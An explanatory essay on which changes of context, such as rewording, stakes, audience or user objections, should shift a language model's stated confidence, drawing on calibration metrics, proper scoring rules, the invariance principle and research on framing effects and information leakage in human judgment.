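# Which changes of context should move a language model's confidence, and which should not

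## What is a model's stated confidence, and what counts as context?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its *stated confidence* is the probability, score or phrase it gives when asked how likely an answer to a factual question is to be correct. This confidence often changes when the surrounding text changes, even though the fact in question stays the same. Distinguishing the sensible changes from the mistaken ones takes some decision theory, some philosophy and many experiments.

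A user has at least five ways to ask a model what year the Simplon railway tunnel between Switzerland and Italy opened.

- Plainly, as above.
- Reworded: "Since which year has the Simplon Tunnel been open?"
- With a warning: a mason will carve the date in stone, and a mistake will cost thousands.
- For a named audience: the answer is for a class of ten-year-olds.
- After an objection: the model has answered 1906, which is right, and the user replies, "I thought it was 1905."

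Each time, the user then asks, "How sure are you?" Suppose the model says 80% for the plain version. Which of the other versions could justify a different number? The mason's charges don't affect when the tunnel opened, so the warning seems to be a reason to check the date, but not to doubt it. The rewording and the audience of ten-year-olds seem just as irrelevant to the date, though children may understand "pretty sure" better than "80%". The objection could justify a different number, because the user might know something relevant. All of these judgments have exceptions (a speaker's choice of words can itself be a clue), but they are a reasonable place to start.

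*Context* here means everything in the model's input except the proposition in question: the wording, the instructions, the consequences of the answer, who will read it, and the conversation so far, including text the model has produced.

### Three numbers that are easy to confuse

A *credence* is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief*, the opening chapter of a textbook on Bayesian epistemology, motivates the idea with a physicist who believes both that nuclear fusion is a viable energy source and that her brakes work. She bets her life on the brakes every time she drives to work, but she would not bet it on fusion. Saying that she "believes" both hides this difference, which a higher credence in the brakes captures. The chapter also separates a credence from a belief *about* a probability. Someone can be 60% confident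 that a party will lose an election without having any opinion on the proposition that the probability of a loss is 60%.

That distinction matters for language models because their stated confidence is text containing a number, and what that number reflects is an open question. Researchers get the number by asking the model for it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, asked models for a best guess and a probability from 0.0 to 1.0 that the guess was correct. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, had models assign a probability to every option of a multiple-choice question, and rescaled the numbers when they did not add up to 1.

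*Token confidence* comes from the model's output probabilities. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Longer answers tend to have smaller products, so researchers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead. If a model splits "1906" into "190" and "6" and gives them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.80, its token confidence is 0.76 using the product and about 0.87 using the geometric mean.

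For yes-or-no propositions, *Are language models rational?* (2024), a philosophical paper on coherence, proposes a neater method. The model is asked a question such as "Is it the case that the tunnel opened in 1906?" Its confidence is the total probability of all the ways of assenting, divided by the total probability of assenting or dissenting. If assent has probability 0.6, dissent 0.2 and evasions 0.2, the model's confidence is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75.

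Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) stress in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that stated and token confidence are not interchangeable, since a model can do well on either and badly on the other. Both also shift with the details of how they are measured. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found only a weak link between stated confidence and the models' internal signal of accuracy. Ordinary users see the stated number and behaviour such as hedging or refusing to answer, but never token probabilities.

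### Scoring confidence

*Calibration* means that a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be right. The following example uses an invented model that gave 100 answers.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 10 points too low |
| 80% | 30 | 24 | 80% | none |
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 10 points too high |

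*Expected calibration error*, or ECE, is the average size of the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each row. Here it is 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 points. ECE ignores the sign of each gap because gaps in opposite directions would otherwise partly cancel. This model's average confidence is 81% and its accuracy is 78%, so comparing only the averages shows 3 points of overconfidence and misses most of the error. With real data, ECE also depends on how the confidence scores are grouped into rows.

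*Discrimination* is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The model in the table gets about 0.55, which is poor even though its calibration looked tolerable. Its 90% answers are right no more often than its 80% answers, so a user has no reason to trust them more.

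The *Brier score* is the average squared distance between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and the score in the table is 0.177. A model that put 78% on every answer would have an ECE of zero, an AUROC of 0.5 and a Brier score of 0.172. It would do better on ECE and Brier score, but its confidence would give no help in picking out the errors, so the three scores are best read together.

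What recommends the Brier score is its honesty property. Suppose the credence in an answer is *p* and the report is *r*. The expected loss is:

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²
= (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the squared term depends on *r*, and it reaches its minimum of zero when *r* = *p*. With a credence of 0.7, the expected loss is 0.21 for reporting 0.7, 0.25 for reporting 0.9, and 0.30 for reporting certainty. Scoring rules of this kind are called strictly proper, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) sets out the theory behind them. If the loss were the distance between report and outcome rather than its square, the expected loss would be 0.42 for a report of 0.7 and only 0.30 for a report of 1, so exaggerating would lower the expected loss. ECE is not proper either, as the lazy model shows.

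If a change of context leaves *p* the same, the report that minimises expected Brier loss also stays the same. So if two of the five versions of the tunnel question have the same *p*, reporting different numbers for them needs a justification other than minimising that loss.

Michael and colleagues preregistered a study of eleven models, all older than today's leading systems. Across the study's question sets, the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were underconfident on easy science and reading questions but overconfident on hard logic problems. In one test, the models guessed a person's age at death from sex and current age, then gave the probability that the guess would fall within a set number of years. For the narrowest range, their average confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability, taken from actuarial tables, was 9.6%.

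Comparable figures for newer models are scarce. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the developers' reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results.

### Good calibration can hide unstable confidence

A model can be well calibrated without being steady. Suppose we ask a model 400 questions, each in two wordings that produce the same answer.

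| Questions | Confidence, first wording | Confidence, second wording | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 90% | 100 |
| 100 | 90% | 70% | 80 |
| 100 | 70% | 90% | 80 |
| 100 | 70% | 70% | 60 |

Under the first wording, the model answers 200 questions with 90% confidence and gets 180 right, and answers another 200 with 70% confidence and gets 140 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. The second wording gives the same totals, but rewording moves the stated confidence by 20 points on half of the questions. A calibration test on either wording, or on both pooled, would not detect this. Detecting it requires comparing the two stated confidences for the same question.

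In the opposite failure, errors in different contexts cancel out. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) tested twelve base models (models without the later training that turns them into assistants) on four datasets, and searched for regions, or kinds of input, where confidence ran too high or too low. In 18 of the 48 pairings of model and dataset, calibration error in the worst region exceeded the overall figure by at least 6 points. Those regions held 41% of the test examples on average.

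Language gives a cruder example. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports that LLaMA3 had an ECE of 4.6% in English and an average of 23.1% in other languages. Its accuracy also dropped outside English, so part of the problem is that its confidence did not drop with it. The kind of confidence matters too. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compared stated confidence with token confidence on multiple-choice questions and found them about equally well calibrated in English, but in African languages the ECE was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token confidence.

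Stability alone does not make a confidence score good. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated a score that depends only on how hard the question is. It had almost no calibration error and an AUROC of 0.83. It was also perfectly stable across rephrasings of an answer, but only because it ignores the answer, so it would have given a contradictory one the same score.

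### Credence, report and action

A change of context can affect a model's credence (how probable it takes the answer to be), its report (what it states about that probability), or its action, such as answering, abstaining, looking the date up or placing a bet. With a credence of 0.65 in both cases, a model might sensibly answer a pub-quiz question but decline to name a drug dose. So if a warning about the consequences of a wrong answer makes a model refuse more often, that alone does not show that the warning made the model less sure.

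Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tried to pull the three apart by experiment. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three settings: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, who is the werewolf in transcripts of a party game of hidden roles, and how a social science experiment came out. For every case they collected 16 responses, namely one numerical probability, two judgments on rough scales and thirteen yes-or-no decisions. Then they asked whether a single hidden number *z* per case, read as a degree of belief, could account for all of them. For decisions the assumed link was

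log-odds of acting = α + β × log-odds of *z*, with β above zero,

so that a higher *z* always makes the action more likely, and α and β together fix the point at which the model tips from no to yes.

For the most capable models, a belief inferred from some of the responses ranked the held-out ones correctly about 80 to 95% of the time. In the best models, the plain numerical report alone recovered more than 90% of the predictive performance. This is decent evidence that asking a strong model for a probability measures something that also guides its choices, at least in one-off decisions like these.

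Smolin and Wilder presented the same decision as a probability threshold, as a pair of error costs, and as a bet with matching payoffs. The weaker models often needed a higher *z* before they would take the bet, an effect that was largely absent in the strongest models. The equation cannot confirm the natural reading, which is that the models' credence stayed fixed and only their action changed. If talk of betting lowered a model's log-odds by the same amount in every case, the fitted α would absorb the drop, and the result would look identical to a higher bar for acting.

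The same study suggests that a model may not have a single credence for each question. The experimenters had two models reason about each case several times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. For a given case, roughly half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A model's own earlier text is therefore part of the context that affects its stated confidence.

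### Does a model have credences at all?

Models may not literally have credences. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that scientists who attribute credences to models generally mean it literally, that it is plausible but unproven that such credences exist, and that the ways of measuring them are questionable even if they do. A stated number comes from one random draw, and another draw might have given a different number. Researchers can instead ask the question a hundred times and count the answers, but the spread depends on sampling settings that the user chooses. Token probabilities are assigned to words rather than to the propositions that credences are about. If a model puts 70% on "Yes" and 12% on "probably", Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine the two into a single credence.

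*Are language models rational?* partly deals with hedged replies by leaving them out of the calculation and treating them as comments on the model's own state. It also raises a more basic doubt about whether models have beliefs at all. It argues that a belief is defective if it is false, but the internal states of a model trained only to predict text have the function of predicting text, true or not, so they are not beliefs. Later training that rewards truthfulness can give these states the function of representing the truth, though the paper concedes a weakness here, because human raters reward what they *believe* to be true. The paper's method for assigning credences also fails for a model that can lie.

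According to *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein want belief attributions to meet conditions of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, and not to rest on a single verbal report. On coherence, *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' probabilities rarely fit together exactly but usually needed only modest adjustment to do so. The best evidence on use is the predictive success in Smolin and Wilder's experiment, which came after Keeling and Street's verdict of "inconclusive". It does not overturn that verdict, because Keeling and Street were asking about real mental states that cause behaviour, and Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models believe anything.

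Numbers can describe a model's confidence if that confidence has enough structure for them to fit, so the objection that models "don't have numbers in their heads" is weaker than it sounds. As *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief* points out, molecules don't carry numbers either, and a temperature scale still describes a gas well.

If the sceptic is right, it makes no sense to ask whether a report is sincere, or whether a warning changed the model's beliefs or only its words. We can still ask whether a stated 80% is accurate as a forecast, whether two reports on the same answer agree, and whether a refusal fits the number that came with it. The algebra of the Brier score also still holds. If *p* is the actual frequency of right answers among cases of a given kind, the best single report for those cases is still *r* = *p*. A user deciding whether to let the mason start carving needs that frequency,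 whether or not the model believes anything about the Simplon Tunnel.

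## What does the invariance principle require of a probability?

To fault a model for giving two different probabilities for the same answer, we need a rule for when they should match. Decision theory has one, originally about choices. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, call it invariance, meaning that a new description of the same options should not change which option someone prefers. The economist Kenneth Arrow called the same requirement extensionality, a term from logic. Arrow (1981), in *Risk Perception in Psychology and Economics*, illustrates it with a shopper's budget. If every price and the shopper's income double, the budget has different numbers but buys exactly the same goods, so the shopper should make the same purchases as before.

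Tversky and Kahneman count invariance among four principles that underlie expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. In this theory, an agent weights the value of each outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. Tversky and Kahneman rank the four principles from easiest to hardest to reject.

- *Cancellation*: ignore any circumstance in which your choice makes no difference. If you prefer prize A to prize B, you should also prefer "A if it rains tomorrow" to "B if it rains tomorrow".
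- *Transitivity*: if you prefer A to B and B to C, you should prefer A to C. Someone who breaks this rule may pay for a series of swaps that ends where it began.
- *Dominance*: if one option is better in some circumstance and at least as good in all the others, take it.
- *Invariance*: the description should make no difference.

Counterexamples by Allais and Ellsberg had led several theorists to drop cancellation, and others had dropped transitivity. In both cases the weaker theory came closer to how people behave. Tversky and Kahneman thought that nobody could make the same move with invariance, because a theory of rational choice without it would no longer be a theory of rational choice. Most theories don't even list it as an axiom. A theory that records a gamble as a set of amounts and probabilities has already assumed it, since the record has no place for the wording. (Critics have since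 objected that a speaker's wording can itself carry information.)

### How people break the rule

McNeil and colleagues gave people statistics on two lung cancer treatments, in terms of either survival or death. Tversky and Kahneman report the results.

| | Survival frame | Mortality frame |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery, per 100 patients | 90 survive the treatment, 68 are alive after one year, 34 after five | 10 die during treatment, 32 by the end of one year, 66 by the end of five |
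| Radiation, per 100 patients | 100 survive the treatment, 77 are alive after one year, 22 after five | none die during treatment, 23 by the end of one year, 78 by the end of five |
| Preferred radiation | 18% of 247 people | 44% of 336 people |

Subtracting each number in one column from 100 gives the other column. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to 0% feels like a bigger gain than raising survival from 90% to 100%. Expertise did not prevent this framing effect. According to Arrow, 84% of physicians preferred surgery in the survival frame and 50% in the mortality frame.

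The best-known example is from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). Students chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. In one version, the first programme saves 200 people for certain, and the second has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Of 152 students, 72% chose the first programme. In the other version, 400 people die for certain under the first programme, and the second has a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 die. Of another 155 students, only 22% chose the first programme.

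Each student saw only one version, so no student gave contradictory answers. But if the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the students (72% minus 22%) would have chosen differently had they seen the other version. Kahneman and Tversky, in *Choices, Values, and Frames* (1984), add that the effect persists when the same people answer both versions within a few minutes. People are puzzled when they see that their answers conflict. They still want the certain option when the question is about lives saved and the gamble when it is about lives lost, but they also want to be consistent.

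In a third experiment, breaking invariance led people to break dominance too. In the 1981 paper, 150 students made two decisions at once. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and 84% took the sure gain. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000, and 87% took the gamble. Together, the two popular choices give a 25% chance of gaining $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760, which is worse than the two rejected options combined, a 25% chance of gaining $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750.

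| Combination | 25% chance | 75% chance | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure gain and risky loss | win $240 | lose $760 | 73% |
| Risky gain and sure loss | win $250 | lose $750 | 3% |

The second combination has the same odds and is $10 better on either outcome. When Tversky and Kahneman showed 86 other students the combinations already added up, all of them chose the second. A version of the paired decisions with smaller amounts and real money gave much the same pattern.

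Their explanation, prospect theory, assumes that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel each further dollar (or life) less than the one before. A sure $240 then feels more than a quarter as good as $1,000, so people are cautious about gains. A loss of $750 feels more than three-quarters as bad as a loss of $1,000, so they gamble to avoid it. A description that moves the reference point can therefore reverse the choice.

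These are all failures of invariance in people's choices. The questions stated the probabilities, and a student who read "one-third" in either version of the disease problem had no reason to believe anything else. So the experiments do not show that rewording changes how likely people think something is, but a different line of research does.

### Putting every version into one form

One way to guarantee invariance is to translate every version of a problem into a single standard form, which Tversky and Kahneman call a canonical representation, and to judge only that form. Vision works roughly this way: a white circle seen from a sharp angle in dim light projects a grey ellipse onto the eye, but we see a white circle. Listeners do something similar when they remember what a sentence meant but forget whether its verb was active or passive. People don't automatically convert their choices to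 a standard form. Adding up the paired gambles would have shown which combination was better, but hardly anyone did it, even though the instructions encouraged them to consider both decisions together.

Probabilities need the same treatment. In another of the 1981 problems, players have a 25% chance of reaching the second stage of a game. Before the game starts, they must choose between $30 for certain and an 80% chance of $45 if they reach that stage. Multiplying the probabilities gives a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $45. In the two-stage version, 74% preferred the $30, but only 42% did when the question stated these overall probabilities directly. The first group seems to have treated the $30 as certain, although it depended on reaching the second stage.

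Finding the right standard form can be hard. Business schools taught students to think in terms of total wealth instead of gains and losses, advice that Kahneman and Tversky call easier to give than to follow. For a public health programme, it isn't clear whether the standard form should be total deaths, deaths from all diseases or deaths from the disease in question. Kahneman and Tversky consider one other way to guarantee invariance, which is to rank options by their plain statistical averages. Saving 200 lives for certain and a one-third chance of saving 600 would then count as equal however they were described. But ranking by averages leaves no room for reasonable caution about money, and many outcomes have no natural unit to average.

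For a language model's confidence, the standard form is a proposition, such as "the Simplon Tunnel opened in 1906", together with the evidence for it.

### From choices to probabilities

Suppose that the mason wants the date in Roman numerals, and someone asks a model how likely it is that the tunnel opened in MCMVI. This is the same proposition as "the tunnel opened in 1906", so it should get the same probability. The rule follows from the basic laws of probability. Let A and B be equivalent propositions. Then A and not-B cannot both be true, and one of them must be, so their probabilities add up to 1. The probabilities of B and not-B also add up to 1. Therefore

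P(A) = 1 − P(not-B) = P(B).

An agent whose credence in a proposition depends on how the proposition is written can be made to lose money. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the proposition is true. An agent with a credence of 0.70 considers $0.70 a fair price and would buy or sell the ticket for that amount. Now suppose the agent prices the ticket at $0.70 when the year on it is written "1906" and at $0.55 when it is written "MCMVI". A trader can sell the agent the first ticket and buy the second from it. Both tickets pay the same amount, so the agent loses $0.15 whether or not the proposition is true.

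| | Tunnel opened in 1906 | Tunnel opened in another year |
|---|---|---|
| Agent buys the "1906" ticket | −$0.70 | −$0.70 |
| Agent sells the "MCMVI" ticket | +$0.55 | +$0.55 |
| "1906" ticket pays the agent | +$1.00 | $0 |
| Agent pays out on the "MCMVI" ticket | −$1.00 | $0 |
| Total | −$0.15 | −$0.15 |

The agent loses $0.15 whatever the date was, and the trader doesn't need to know anything about tunnels. Accepting a price is a choice, which connects the rule for probabilities to the rule for choices. An agent whose preferences obeyed invariance would not pay more for one ticket than for the other.

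Models rarely bet, and traders like this one are scarce. Arrow makes a similar point about markets, where some mistakes persist because nobody can profit from them. An agent can also protect itself with a margin. If it buys at $0.08 below its price and sells at $0.08 above, it pays $0.62 for the first ticket and gets $0.63 for the second, so the trader loses a cent. The margin removes the agent's loss but not the real fault, which is the disagreement between its two credences.

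The Brier score, the squared difference between confidence and outcome, gives an argument for invariance that doesn't involve a trader. If the tunnel did open in 1906, reports of 0.70 and 0.55 have an average loss of 0.146, while reporting their mean, 0.625, both times has a loss of 0.141. If it didn't, the losses are 0.396 and 0.391. In both cases the mean lowers the loss by exactly a quarter of the squared gap between the reports. That is only 0.006 for a gap of 15 points but 0.04 for a gap of 40, so large variations reduce accuracy much more than small ones.

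The trader cannot exploit an agent that assigns the true answer a probability of 0.20 under both wordings, but that agent is further from the truth than one that assigns it 0.70 under one wording and 0.55 under the other. Averaging the second agent's two probabilities is not always the best way to make them consistent, because one may rest on better reasoning.

The rule applies to propositions, and "my answer is correct" is a different proposition when the answer is different. If one wording leads a model to answer 1906 with 70% confidence and another leads it to answer 1905 with 60%, invariance does not require the confidences to match. They are still incoherent, because the tunnel cannot have opened in both years and the probabilities add up to 130%. An agent that bought both tickets at those prices would pay $1.30 and get back at most $1.

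### Judging the description instead of the event

People do assign different probabilities to the same event under different descriptions. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed a theory of how. It attaches judged probability to descriptions, which the theory calls hypotheses, instead of to the events themselves. Each hypothesis has some amount of support, *s*, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. If exactly one of A and B is true, the judged probability of A is

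P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Suppose "1906" has a support of 6 and "some other year" has a support of 4. The judged probability of 1906 is then 6/10, or 60%. If we spell out the alternatives as "1904, 1905, 1907 or some other year", their support might rise to 6, because the longer description brings particular years to mind. The judged probability of 1906 would then drop to 6/12, or 50%, even though nothing about the tunnel has changed.

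The theory's name for this is *unpacking*. In general, as Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, set it out, if A is a broad description of the same event as "A1 or A2", then

s(A) ≤ s(A1 or A2) ≤ s(A1) + s(A2).

In one example, "Joe will fly to Miami this year" gets no more support than "Joe will fly to Miami this year for business or for pleasure". When business and pleasure trips are judged separately, their combined support is at least as high as that of the second statement.

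Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the idea by describing a 22-year-old woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of the doctors estimated the probability of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list, which also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. All of them knew the patient had exactly one condition. On the short list, "none of the above" got 50% on average. On the long list, the same possibilities got a total of 69%. The estimate for gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%, though the patient and her symptoms were the same.

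In a second experiment, 52 physicians at Tel Aviv University were told about a man admitted with a heart attack, and each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes. The average estimates were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer than that. These should add up to 100%, but they add up to 164%. If a ticket on each outcome paid $1 when that outcome happened, someone who bought all four at those prices would pay $1.64 and get back $1.

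The inflation seems to come from leaving alternatives unnamed, and to disappear when there is only one alternative and it is obvious. To test whether people simply overrate whatever they are asked about, Redelmeier and colleagues asked 149 medical students in Toronto about the same patient. Half judged the probability that he would survive his stay in hospital, and half judged the probability that he would die there. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%.

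More evidence can make the problem worse. Suppose a murder has five equally plausible suspects, and people give "one of the others" only a fraction *w* of the support they would give the other four if they judged them one by one. Each suspect's probability is then 1/(1 + 4*w*), and the total is 5/(1 + 4*w*), which is 100% when *w* is 1 but 167% when *w* is 0.5. In a study that Brenner and Koehler describe, the total was higher when the case file implicated all five suspects more strongly. They attribute this to people being less inclined to go through the other suspects in turn when the case against one is strong.

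Unpacking also affects what people do. Redelmeier and colleagues described a woman with fever and headache to 148 medical students and mentioned either sinusitis alone or sinusitis and four other possible diagnoses, most of them serious. Of the students given only sinusitis, 20% would have ordered a brain scan, compared with 32% of those given the longer list.

### Missing an equivalence and ignoring one

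The two groups of doctors may have made different kinds of mistake. According to Redelmeier and colleagues, the longer list of diagnoses could have reminded the Stanford doctors of diseases that they had overlooked. A doctor who lowers the estimate for gastroenteritis after hearing "appendicitis" is not being irrational, because the word fills a gap in the doctor's list of possible diagnoses even though it adds no information about the patient. The Tel Aviv physicians' problem was attention rather than memory, since anyone who considers whether a patient will live for more than ten years knows that he might live for five.

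Such gaps can be large. "The tunnel opened in 1906", "the tunnel opened in MCMVI" and "the tunnel opened in a year that is twice the 162nd prime number" are equivalent, since the 162nd prime is 953. Someone who gives the first 80% and the last 2% has probably not worked out the prime. A trader who has worked it out could make a certain profit from this person, but in much the same way that a trader with a guidebook could profit from someone who didn't know the date. The standard laws of probability, however, give every mathematical truth a probability of 1, so an agent that obeyed them perfectly would know the 162nd prime and every other theorem, which no person or model does.

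Tversky and Kahneman's version of the principle is slightly less strict. It covers descriptions that the decision maker would, on reflection, recognise as the same problem, and it requires the same choice even without that reflection. How much reflection to expect from an agent with limited time depends on how much time and effort it takes. Tversky and Kahneman conceded in their 1981 paper that people choosing a portfolio of investments would need a computer to combine all their options. Someone who misses an equivalence that is hard to find may have used their effort sensibly.

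Once an agent has seen that two descriptions are equivalent, it no longer has an excuse for giving them different probabilities. Someone who learns that twice the 162nd prime is 1906 should drop the 2% and keep the 80%, because the 2% came from not knowing which year the description picked out. Averaging the two would throw information away. If the person accepts the arithmetic and still keeps both numbers, more calculation won't help. Kahneman and Tversky's puzzled students were close to this position. They could see that the two disease problems were the same, but they still leaned towards a different answer in each, which is why Kahneman and Tversky compare framing effects to optical illusions rather than arithmetic errors.

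Some equivalences are so easy to respect that doing so proves little. Windschitl (2000) points out in *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity of Perceived Certainty* that asking for a probability reminds people how the scale works. Most people know that 30% for one possibility leaves 70% for the other, but they find it harder to make the numbers add up to 100% when there are more than two possibilities. So the Toronto students' 99% may partly reflect familiarity with percentages. A model that gives 70% to "yes" and 30% to "no" may likewise have simply subtracted from 100.

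Most rewordings that a model encounters are more like the change from "1906" to "MCMVI" than like the prime number example. Connecting "When did the tunnel open?" with "Since which year has it been open?" requires no calculation, so a lack of computing time does not excuse a model that gives the same answer to both with very different confidence. But unlike the students who answered both disease problems within minutes, the model may get the two questions in separate conversations. It can then be consistent only by reducing each question to the same proposition without seeing the other.

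## When is the wording of a question evidence about its answer?

A doctor can tell a patient that 85% of people given a new treatment survive for five years, or that 15% die within five years. The two descriptions are *logically equivalent*, meaning that each must be true if the other is. The invariance principle, as Tversky and Kahneman applied it, requires the same response to both. But the doctor chose one description over the other, and if doctors don't choose at random, the choice may be evidence about the treatment.

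For this reason, Sher and McKenzie (2006) proposed a more demanding standard in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*. Two descriptions are *information equivalent* when a listener can draw no relevant inference from the speaker's choice between them. *Information leakage* occurs when the listener can draw such an inference.

Sher and McKenzie argue in *Framing effects and rationality* that the case for the older standard does not describe anyone in an experiment. They accept that if A and B are logically equivalent, anything that follows from A also follows from B, so knowing either one should have the same effects. But a participant knows A only because a speaker said "A", and the fact that the speaker said "A" is not equivalent to the fact that the speaker said "B".

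### Half-empty cups and successful teams

Speakers do choose their wording systematically, and they tend to mention whatever there is more of than they expected. In one of Sher and McKenzie's experiments, participants rolled a die six times and described the outcome. Some had a die with one black side and five white ones, and others had a die with five black sides and one white. When three of the six rolls came up black, 83% of the people whose die had one black side reported the number of black rolls, compared with 36% of those whose die had five. Six rolls produce an average of one black result with the first die and five with the second, so three was more than the first group would expect and fewer than the second group would.

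Listeners pick up on this. Fisher (2020), in *Meaning and framing*, recounts an experiment by McKenzie and Nelson in which a woman leaves her kitchen, returns to find that the contents of a glass have changed, and describes the glass. Participants judged from her description whether the glass had been full or empty before.

| Glass now | Mary's "full" wording | Said it had been full | Mary's "empty" wording | Said it had been full |
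|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter full | "¼ full" | 35% | "¾ empty" | 94% |
| Half full | "½ full" | 50% | "½ empty" | 80% |
| Three quarters full | "¾ full" | 56% | "¼ empty" | 79% |

In every row, people were more likely to think the glass had been full when Mary called it partly empty, though the gap in the bottom row was not statistically significant. "Empty" is the less usual way to describe a glass, so it is a stronger clue. Sher and McKenzie found the same pattern in behaviour. They had people pour water from a full cup into an empty one until both held the same amount. When asked for "a half-empty cup", people more often handed over the one that had started full.

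A speaker's wording can also reveal an opinion. In an older study by Duchon and colleagues, people playing managers gave a research team a bigger budget when they read that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than when they read that 20 of the 50 had failed. Sher and McKenzie later had participants report a research team's record to a supervisor. They described the team as either brilliant or hopeless, but gave it the same record in both cases. Participants were more likely to report the number of successes when the team was described as brilliant. A manager who hears about successes therefore has some reason to think that the speaker rates the team highly. Levy (2022), in *Framing provides reasons*, treats this as implicit testimony, which a rational listener should take into account like any other testimony.

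Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a common rival explanation, that words such as "lean" and "success" simply have pleasant associations. This can't explain the glass example, since neither "full" nor "empty" makes water sound better. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments by Leong and colleagues that tested the two explanations more directly. People rated a basketball player as more valuable if he "made 40% of shots" than if he "missed 60%". A separate group estimated how well a typical player shoots, and guessed lower after reading "made" than after reading "missed". Another group read both the made and missed percentages, so the wording favoured neither, along with one of those guesses about typical players. Their ratings shifted with the guess in much the same way as the earlier ratings had with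 the wording, so the inference about typical players was enough on its own to produce the effect.

People who knew basketball well showed a much smaller effect, presumably because they already knew how often a typical player scores. In a medical example, the same people showed as large an effect as everyone else.

### The conditional-independence test

Let H be the proposition in question, *f* the wording, and E everything else the listener knows. The wording may move the credence in H only if

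P(H | E, *f*) differs from P(H | E).

If the two are equal, H is independent of the wording given E, and a listener who shifts is making a mistake. Bayes' theorem shows when they differ:

odds of H after hearing *f* = odds of H before × P(*f* | H, E) / P(*f* | not-H, E).

The wording is evidence about H only if speakers are more or less likely to use it when H is true than when H is false. In this invented example, H is "the new treatment beats the standard one", and the patient starts with a credence of 0.5 in H. Doctors say "85% survive" with probability 0.8 if the new treatment is better and 0.5 if it isn't. The table adds two other ways of choosing the words.

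| Who chooses the words | What the patient hears | Probability of hearing it if H is true | Probability if H is false | Credence in H afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary doctors | "85% survive" | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Ordinary doctors | "15% die" | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| A coin | either | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| A salesman who always picks the cheerful version | "85% survive" | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

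With ordinary doctors, the patient hears "85% survive" 65% of the time and the other wording 35% of the time. The patient's confidence is 0.62 after the first wording and 0.29 after the second. The average, weighted by how often each is heard, is 0.65 × 0.62 + 0.35 × 0.29, or about 0.5, which was the patient's confidence before hearing either. If one wording raises the patient's confidence, the other must lower it.

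The wording of a sentence can leak only information beyond what the sentence states, such as how a treatment compares with others. A patient who is asked how many patients in 100 will die within five years should say 15 under either wording, because E already includes that number. If she also knows that the standard treatment has an 80% survival rate, she already knows how the two treatments compare, and the doctor's phrasing adds nothing, as with the basketball experts.

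E is also what the listener knows, which is not always what the experimenter knows. In a framing experiment, the experimenters assign the wording at random, so it is uninformative, as McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge. But participants who don't know about the randomisation can still reasonably treat the wording as somebody's choice.

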